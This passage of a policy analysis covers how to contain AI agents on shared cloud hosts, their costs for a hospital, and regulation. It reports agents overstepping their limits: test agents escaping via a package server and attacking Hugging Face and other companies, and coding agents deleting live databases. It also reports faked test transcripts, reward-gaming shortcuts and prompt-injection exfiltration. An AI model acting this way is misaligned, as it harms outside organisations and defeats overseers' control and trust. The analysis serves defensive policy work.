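| An escape to the host through a hypervisor flaw such as Januscape | Sole tenancy, for attacks by other customers; confidential computing, for data in memory but not for a crash | Egress limits | Sole tenancy removes the shared host; the rest is judgement |
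| A neighbour reading a key through the processor | Sole tenancy; short-lived credentials, if the key is one | A separate account; egress limits on the victim | The attack needs a shared host |
| OpenAI's agents reaching the internet through the package server | A ban on indirect egress; a safer package service | A VM in place of a container; sole tenancy | Agents got out before taking over a VM; the remedy is judgement |
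| The spread from one Hugging Face worker to several clusters | Narrower and shorter-lived credentials; separate accounts; faster monitoring | Sole tenancy; confidential computing | Judgement, though one narrow credential did hold |
| Anthropic's models attacking real companies during tests | Egress limits | A stronger sandbox; sole tenancy | The connection was open by mistake; Anthropic agrees |
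| Replit's agent deleting live records | A separate test database; a rule against deletion | A microVM; sole tenancy; confidential computing | Separation saved the records in all 15 reconstructed sessions; the rule is judgement |
| An email with hidden instructions that make an agent send data out | Egress limits; access to fewer records | A microVM; sole tenancy | Judgement; it fails if the destination is on the approved list |
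| The AWS database outage of October 2025 | None of these measures | All of them | Running VMs stayed healthy but could not reach the database |

Sole tenancy helps in only the first two rows, and nobody has publicly confirmed that a criminal has used either kind of attack against a customer of a large cloud. Limits on networks and credentials help in most of the other rows, which supports spending on them first. Sole tenancy may still be worthwhile, because an escape into a records system might do far more harm than the more common failures.

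### A hospital agent that runs 1,000 sessions a day

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to sort referral letters and runs it 1,000 times a day. Like the session in AWS's example, each one lasts ten minutes, uses the processor for one of those minutes, calls ten tools and briefly needs 2.5 gigabytes of memory. Most sessions fall within a ten-hour working day, so about 17 run at once.

At the basic level, the sessions run in ordinary containers on three shared VMs, each with 8 vCPUs and 16 gigabytes of memory. AWS's *Amazon ECS Pricing* lists no extra charge for the container management software, so the hospital pays only for the VMs. The VMs stay on overnight for the occasional late session.

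At the middle level, each session has its own microVM and short-lived credentials. AWS checks every tool call against the hospital's rules and keeps logs.

At the strictest level, each session runs in a full VM on a machine that no other company uses, the same rules and logs apply, and a model reads the record of every session. AWS charges for a full hour of each dedicated VM even if the hospital needs it for ten minutes. The calculation assumes that a dedicated VM has the same hourly rate as an ordinary one and that a VM a quarter of the basic size costs a quarter as much.

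| Monthly cost | Basic: shared containers | Middle: microVM with limits | Strictest: sole tenancy and full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers for the sessions | $624 | $201 | $2,168 |
| Regional fee for sole tenancy | – | – | $1,440 |
| Checks on tool calls | – | $9 | $9 |
| Logs | – | $1 | $1 |
| A model reading every session | – | – | $1,188 |
| Total | $624 | $211 | $4,806 |
| Cost per session | 2.1 cents | 0.7 cents | 16 cents |

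The middle level is safer and cheaper than the basic one. The hospital pays the same for its shared VMs whether or not anybody is using them, but it pays for the microVMs only while they work. Switching the shared VMs off outside working hours would reduce their cost to $260, still slightly more than the microVMs. A hospital with a steadier workload, or with spare VMs it already pays for, could find containers cheaper. The comparison does not depend entirely on AWS's special price for agents. On Fargate, AWS's general service for running containers in microVMs, the same sessions would cost about $269 with 3 gigabytes of memory each.

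The strictest level costs nearly 23 times as much as the middle one. The hospital could reduce that cost by reusing each dedicated VM for several sessions within the hour, provided it wiped the VM between sessions. Reusing a VM without wiping it would save more but let one session's mistakes affect the next.

All three totals exclude the agent's AI model, which might well cost more than the microVM. They also exclude backups, data transfer and any firewall that inspects traffic.

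The largest omitted cost is staff. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or at least four full-time jobs. A hospital that already has a security team on call would pay much less, but false alarms would still take up staff time. If the monitoring wrongly flagged 1% of sessions and each alarm took half an hour to resolve, that would add up to five hours a day. The hospital might do better to have a model read only a sample of sessions, which would cost $24 a month for a 2% sample, and to rely on fixed rules for the actions it fears most.

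### Whether low-risk agents need all this

Moving from the middle level to the strictest costs about $55,000 a year. If a serious breach through the agent would cost the hospital $5 million, the extra protection is worth the money only if it lowers the yearly chance of such a breach by more than 1.1 percentage points. The hospital has no good evidence that sole tenancy would lower it that much for an agent that already has its own microVM. For an agent that answers questions about visiting hours, where the worst plausible loss might be $50,000, the strictest level would cost more than it saved even if it prevented that loss every year.

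However, the hospital's calculation leaves out harm to others. If its agent escaped onto a shared host, the other customers on that host would suffer most of the damage. The danger to them depends on the model's abilities and the strength of the sandbox, and very little on the job the hospital gave the agent. An agent that answers questions about visiting hours may run on the same model as one that finds software flaws, and a hidden instruction could redirect it to another task.

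A low-risk task is a good reason to skip sole tenancy and full review, but not to run model-written code in an ordinary container. A microVM, a short list of network destinations and a credential limited to what the task needs would cost this hospital about $7 a day and take some work to set up. The visiting-hours agent may need to read only a public web page, and it needs no credential for patient data.

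The hospital should also consider using dedicated VMs for the systems it most wants to protect, rather than for an agent. AWS's regional fee covers any number of dedicated VMs, so the $1,440 a month that would isolate one agent could instead help isolate the whole records system from other customers' agents. The hospital would then have to keep its own agents in a different account, or AWS might place them on the same machines as the records system.

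## What current rules require and whether agents need their own

A US hospital could run its referral agent in an ordinary container on a machine shared with other customers without automatically breaking the federal rule on health data. The rule requires the hospital to assess its risks and reduce them to a reasonable level, but lets it choose how to isolate the agent. Most rules that affect cloud computing are similar. They get stricter as the data becomes more sensitive or the service more important, but barely address what else runs on the machine.

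| Rule | What makes it apply or makes it stricter | What it says about other tenants |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule (US health data) | The system holds electronic patient data | Nothing specific |
| DORA (EU finance) | The function is important, or many firms depend on the provider | Nothing specific |
| Critical third parties regime (UK finance) | A failure could threaten the financial system | Nothing specific |
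| FedRAMP (US government cloud services) | Losing or exposing the data would do more harm | Shared resources must not leak information |
| Defense Department impact levels | The data is more sensitive | From level 5, no physical sharing with tenants outside the federal government |

None of the five appears to set separate terms for AI agents, and only the Defense Department's asks who the neighbours are.

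### US health data

The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the "business associates" that handle patient data for them. Its text, in eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, does not mention AI or shared hosts, but some of its requirements suit agents well. A hospital may give access to patient data only to "persons or software programs" to which it has granted rights, so it has to authorise an agent as it would any other program. It must also record activity in its systems, keep retrievable copies of patient data and reassess its security when its operations change, as they surely do when it installs an agent that can read patients' records.

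Other parts of the rule assume a human user. It defines authentication as confirming that "a person is the one claimed", and it requires sanctions for staff who break security policies. A hospital can discipline a clerk who deletes records, but it can only change an agent's settings or remove it.

The rule explicitly requires isolation only for clearinghouses, which are companies that process health claims. A clearinghouse that belongs to a larger organisation must keep its patient data from the rest of that organisation. Regulators were therefore willing to require separation where they saw a particular danger, which in this case was access by staff elsewhere in the organisation rather than by outsiders using the same machine.

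The hospital must guard against "reasonably anticipated" threats. Before July 2026, it might have argued that nobody could expect an agent to break out of its sandbox and attack another organisation. That argument is much weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of agents attacking outsiders, so the rule has in effect become stricter, though its text has not changed. But the rule also lets each organisation consider its size and the cost of protection, so a small clinic could lawfully do less than a large hospital.

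Cloud providers have duties of their own. The US health department, HHS, says in guidance last reviewed in January 2023 that a provider storing encrypted patient data is a business associate even if it lacks the decryption key. The provider has to consider what a malicious actor could do with the administrative tools that manage its storage, memory, network connections and processors. HHS does not mention other tenants, but an agent that took over a host or a control plane would have that kind of access.

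Under HIPAA, a hospital's contract with its cloud provider must require the provider to report any security incident it becomes aware of, including attempts. An agent's escape onto the hospital's host would arguably qualify even if the agent read nothing. But HHS says a provider need not notify its customer of a breach if the data was properly encrypted and the key is safe. The reporting duty also depends on the provider noticing the incident, and neither Google nor AWS noticed months of experiments with processor leaks.

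In December 2024 HHS proposed a much more demanding version of the rule. Hospitals would have to divide their networks into segments, map how patient data moves through them, and have procedures for restoring important systems within 72 hours. Each business associate would need an expert's written analysis of its safeguards every year, with a certificate that the analysis was accurate. Segmentation would help contain a hospital's own agent, but not another customer's agent on the same host. The yearly analysis might at least make the provider describe its defences.

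The proposal would not have settled the question of agents either. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, HHS could have set rules for AI but asked for comments instead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has postponed the expected final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified it as a long-term action. The firm suspects that only the less controversial parts will survive. The existing rule remains in force.

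The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), a post by a trade group for makers of health-record software, points out that the proposed HIPAA security rule requires passwords to follow "current authoritative source recommendations" without naming the source. A rule that required "current best practice" for containing agents would be even harder to follow, since Google considers gVisor suitable for untrusted code while Abdollahi and colleagues call it insufficient.

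### Financial rules

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers how they manage technology risks, test their systems, report incidents and deal with suppliers. A bank stays responsible for its technology even when a cloud company runs it.

DORA also lets European authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly. According to Spain's market regulator, CNMV (2025), the authorities collected financial firms' registers of technology contracts, then assessed how critical each supplier was. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies. The list reproduced by PwC Legal includes the European businesses of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

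Under DORA, an overseer can demand information, inspect a provider and recommend changes. A provider can be fined for obstructing an inspection or withholding information, but if it rejects a recommendation, it only has to explain why. National authorities can then, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service. This threat isn't very credible for a large cloud, because moving a country's banks off it at short notice might do more harm than the original weakness. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though DORA's third-party list includes some EU subsidiaries. An overseer that wanted to examine a hypervisor would probably need help from engineers at the American parent company.

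OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but there is no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) links the idea to banks' growing dependence on these companies. If the authorities designated OpenAI, it would be because many banks could not work without its models. They could then ask how it contains its agents, but a less widely used developer with equally dangerous agents would remain outside their oversight.

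Britain's regime for critical third parties follows similar reasoning. The Treasury decides which suppliers it covers, and the Bank of England and two other regulators supervise them under rules that took effect in January 2025. The suppliers must identify the systems and subcontractors their important services rely on, control changes to those services, rehearse severe disruptions and report serious incidents. If a provider's own agent made a harmful change to a shared database service, the rules on changes would apply as they would to an engineer's mistake. But they do not cover which customers may share a host. Business Quarter reports that European and British regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers, which should make it harder for a provider to give regulators different accounts of the same failure.

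### Government clouds

FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services for its agencies, takes its requirements from NIST's catalogue of security controls. For systems of moderate or high importance, one control requires providers to prevent unintended transfers of information through shared resources. This control may not cover processor leaks, because NIST's explanatory note excludes covert channels, which deliberately pass information through timing or storage and are closely related to the side channels that leaked the key on Google's cloud. The catalogue has a separate control for analysing covert channels, but FedRAMP's standard sets of requirements omit it.

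The Defense Department goes further in its *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, first published in 2015, which sorts data into impact levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, from material cleared for the public up to secret information. At level 4, a provider may separate the department from other customers with virtual machines and similar methods. Level 5, which covers more sensitive unclassified data and some national security systems, requires physical separation from tenants outside the federal government, although the department and other federal agencies can still share machines. Level 6 requires dedicated infrastructure for classified work.

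Level 5 is the best precedent for the separation view because it has required cloud companies to keep outside customers off certain hosts for years, and the companies have built regions that comply. But it separates tenants by who they are, regardless of what they run. A federal agency's coding agent may share a machine with a level 5 system, while a florist's website may not. This makes sense if the concern is a hostile foreign customer, but an agent that breaks out because its task is impossible could do so as easily from a trusted agency's account as from any other.

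### The Five Eyes guidance

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published the most direct official advice on agents. The advice is not binding, but an auditor or a court could well use it to judge whether an organisation had been careful.

The agencies advise organisations to handle agent security within their existing security frameworks "rather than treating it as a separate or standalone discipline". They reason that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems", which run on ordinary hardware, communicate over ordinary networks and face many of the same threats as other software. They recommend familiar protections such as least privilege, overlapping defences, monitoring and incident response plans. Much of this advice resembles AWS's own.

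But the guidance also says that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It says they should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should consider whether they need an agent at all, since simplifying or abolishing a repetitive process may be safer than automating it. No comparable advice exists for databases or web servers, which hospitals use for sensitive work every day.

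The agencies have several reasons for this caution. Agents may behave differently in tests than in real work, so good test results may not carry over. They may also find a shortcut that technically meets a goal but defeats its purpose. For example, an agent told to keep a server running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. Existing lists of threats may miss attacks specific to agents, and security tests for agents are still immature. In their guidance, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise containment and the ability to undo mistakes over efficiency.

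The document discusses permissions throughout. The agencies say that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. In one example, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and gives it wide access to email, contracts and payments so it can work without interruptions. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's name, and the logs look normal. In another example, an agent that installs software updates can write to any file. Somebody asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs, along with the evidence in them, because its permissions allow it.

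For isolation, the agencies recommend dividing systems into segments, keeping high-risk agents in separate domains and preventing agents from altering logs. These measures apply to an organisation's own systems, and the guidance does not discuss other tenants or shared hosts. A hospital could therefore follow it fully and still know nothing about the agents other tenants run on the same hosts.

Supporters of the ordinary-tenant view can quote the advice to use existing frameworks, and supporters of stricter containment can quote the limit to low-risk tasks. The two are compatible if the first is about how to assess agents and the second is about when to give them riskier work. A hospital can assess an agent through its normal security process and conclude that nobody yet knows enough to trust the agent with patient records. The agencies recommend deploying agents step by step, "beginning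 with clearly defined low‑risk tasks", which suggests a starting point more than a permanent limit.

Even so, the guidance is not entirely consistent. It calls for human approval before high-stakes actions and agreement among several agents before moderate ones, although an organisation that obeyed the low-risk limit would have no agents taking either kind of action. It also opens by noting that agents already support "mission-critical capabilities" in critical infrastructure and defence. The agencies probably expected many readers to ignore the limit and wanted to give them some protection. The guidance also doesn't define "low-risk", so a supplier selling a hospital an agent for sorting referrals can call the task administrative, while the hospital's security team can point out that a lost referral might delay a cancer diagnosis.

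### NIST's standards and the European investigations

NIST's approach is closer to the first half of the Five Eyes advice. In August 2025 it proposed a set of "overlays", which adapt its existing catalogue of controls to particular uses, including one for single agents and another for groups of agents. In January 2026 it asked for advice on securing agents, and AWS replied that they need no new security paradigm. The following month NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes work on agents' identities and on how agents connect to other systems.

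NIST's standards are voluntary for most companies. But FedRAMP draws on NIST's catalogue of security controls, so the government could require its cloud suppliers to follow an overlay for agents without a new law. The overlay could, for example, extend the control on shared resources to cover timing leaks wherever a provider runs model-written code. Large suppliers would have a reason to give commercial customers the same protection, because maintaining two versions of a hypervisor costs money.

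In Europe, enforcement may begin before such standards are ready. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly this month, over the incidents in which their agents attacked other organisations. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models. Since August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

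The Next Web reports that some lawyers argue the Act does not cover these tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. The lawyers' reading is plausible, because at least one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, and the companies were testing the models, not selling a service. Developers would struggle to find out whether a model was dangerous if they had to satisfy the full Act before their first experiment.

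However, the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which could include a test whose agents reached Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could answer that the phrase refers to a planned trial of a system's intended use, and that OpenAI never intended its agents to reach Hugging Face. The Commission may have an easier case where a developer was testing a model it already sold, since the exemption covers only work done before a model's release. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. If a company lost control of a test, the Commission could ask whether it had met those duties for the models it already sold.

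The outcome matters for hospitals because a hacking test with the usual safeguards off is probably the most dangerous thing a well-known company does with an agent. If the exemption covers such tests, the law would regulate a model's behaviour when it books a patient's appointment but not when its developer asks it to break into computer systems. Even a victory for the Commission would impose duties only on developers, not on the cloud company that rented out the machines.

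### Which agents a rule should cover

A rule for agents needs a trigger, a test companies can use to determine when the rule applies. The rule could cover every agent, only those whose models have shown dangerous abilities, or only those with powerful permissions or sensitive data. The table applies each trigger to a hospital's scheduling assistant, a coding agent that can change a bank's live systems, and a developer's test of how well a model can hack.

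| Trigger | Scheduling assistant | Coding agent with production access | Hacking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being an agent | Covered, usually for little benefit | Covered | Covered, but no more strictly than the assistant |
| The model's measured capability | Covered if it runs on a leading model | Missed if its model is poor at hacking | Covered |
| Permissions and data | Depends on what it can see and change | Covered | Often missed, because the agent starts with few permissions |

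The simplest rule would cover every agent. Nobody would need to test a model first, and the rule would apply to new models from the day they appeared. But it would soon cover a great deal of office software and still miss some very damaging programs, such as the ordinary automation that erased DynamoDB's addresses at AWS in 2025. A company could also try to avoid the rule by having a person click "approve" before each action, even though reviewers soon do this by reflex.

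Such a broad rule has to be cheap to follow. It could require every agent to have its own identity, a separate kernel for any code it writes, and a log it cannot change. A hospital would probably not object to the cost of these measures. Requiring sole tenancy and a full review of every session would make the scheduling assistant far more expensive to run, for little benefit.

The second trigger, capability, best fits the danger to other tenants because that danger depends little on the job an agent was given. The AI Act already uses a similar trigger, putting extra duties on the developers of the most capable models. It presumes that a model belongs in that group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

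However, measurements of a model's ability quickly go out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through AISI's hardest simulated network, but two later OpenAI models did so in every run they completed. A regulator that had approved shared hosting based on the first result would have had to reverse its decision within months. Scores also depend on the tools and time that testers allow. Anyone can download an open-weight model, train it further and remove its refusals, after which no developer's rating describes the model the tenant is running.

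Capability also doesn't reliably predict the most common kind of damage. Replit's agent needed no hacking skill to delete a database it could already log in to. Older, cheaper models can be easier to fool with hidden instructions, so a hospital that chose one to avoid a rule based on capability might get an agent that is easier for strangers to take over.

Permissions are a better guide to what an agent could do to its owner. The Five Eyes agencies contrast a calendar bot that can see only its user's meetings with one that can see everybody's. In a hospital, a full list of appointments shows who is attending the cancer clinic, and an assistant that can edit the list could take a patient off it. The same product would need only light controls if it were limited to one user's calendar, but strict ones if it had this wider access. Regulators would find rules based on permissions familiar, since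 HIPAA's requirements already depend on the data involved and DORA's on how important a function is.

The weakness of a permissions rule is that a list of permissions describes what someone meant an agent to have, not everything it can reach. PocketOS lost its database because a coding agent found a key that nobody had assigned to it. OpenAI's test agents had no direct internet connection and had been granted only modest access, so a permissions rule might have put them in the lightest category a few weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. The rule could count everything an agent can reach, but to apply it, OpenAI would have needed to know that its package server connected to the internet and that agents could take over the server.

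The hacking test is easier to identify by the activity itself, because a developer knows when it has switched off a model's safeguards and told the model to attack something. Whatever the model's score, a rule could require separate infrastructure, no indirect route to the internet and a person with authority to stop the test. The July attack and all four of Anthropic's break-ins happened during tests of this kind. The rule would cover only the few organisations that run such tests, so it could be strict without burdening hospitals or ordinary programmers. It would not cover criminals using open-weight models, but they are unlikely to register under any hosting rule.

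A rule triggered by an agent's permissions should apply to the customer, such as a hospital or bank, because the customer decides what its agent can access. A rule on hacking tests should apply to whoever runs the test, since they choose to create the danger to outsiders and should have to contain it. The cloud provider controls the boundary between tenants and has to assume that some tenant is running a very capable agent without disclosing it. A capability threshold would therefore be more useful for setting how strong the provider's barriers between all tenants must be than for deciding which customers to restrict.

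Existing rules largely cover a hospital's own agent, as defenders of the ordinary-tenant view can argue. HIPAA requires hospitals to limit which programs can reach patient data, record what those programs do and keep copies of the data. Better compliance would prevent many of the losses that agents have caused, and a special rule for agents would add little beyond a clearer explanation of these duties. The argument is weaker for agents run by other tenants and for hacking tests. A hospital has no authority over another tenant, HHS's guidance addresses the problem only by implication, and lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act covers tests.

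### Who could check

A customer cannot see which other tenants share its host, so it cannot tell whether a provider is obeying a rule about them. Confidential computing helps only a little. The processor can give a customer signed evidence about the hardware and software protecting its VM, but the evidence does not identify the other tenants.

Banks have more rights than most customers. For important functions, DORA requires contracts that let a bank inspect and audit its provider. But the bank may have to accept another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights, as searching a shared host for other people's agents certainly would. Under HIPAA, a hospital relies mainly on its provider's written promises. The yearly expert analysis in the delayed proposal would improve on this by checking whether safeguards were in place, but it would not prove that a hypervisor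 had no unknown flaws.

The provider knows which VMs share a host but often doesn't know what they are running. It can identify sessions in its own agent products, such as AgentCore or Azure's sandboxes. An agent on an ordinary rented VM is much harder to recognise, because its calls to a model are encrypted, or never leave the VM if the customer runs the model there. An inspector could therefore enforce a rule that kept a provider's own agent sandboxes off hosts that run hospitals' VMs, but not a rule that kept all agents off them.

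Starting with the customers who need protection would be easier than deciding whether each neighbouring program is an agent, because existing records identify some of those customers. A provider that handles patient data for a US hospital has a contract acknowledging it, and European banks list their cloud contracts in registers that regulators already collect. The provider could offer these customers hosts that don't run unrelated customers' workloads, as the Defense Department requires at level 5.

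An outside auditor could check this without learning what any other customer was doing. The provider would show, for a random sample of hosts and dates, whether a protected customer's VM had been on the same machine as another company's workload at the same time, with codes in place of customer names. The auditor could also secretly rent a few machines, run harmless software on them and check whether the records listed those machines correctly. FedRAMP already uses independent assessors, and DORA's overseers can inspect providers, so either system could add this check without a new institution. In Europe, the overseer might still have to persuade an American parent company to hand over the records.

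Hacking tests need a different kind of inspector, one with the power to stop a test and access to records that the agents cannot alter. In June, OpenAI's own responders saw agents misusing the package server and let the test continue. An inspector who could only read a report afterwards could not have stopped it. Some of the July transcripts contained faked results, so an inspector who relied on them could have approved a test that was already out of control.
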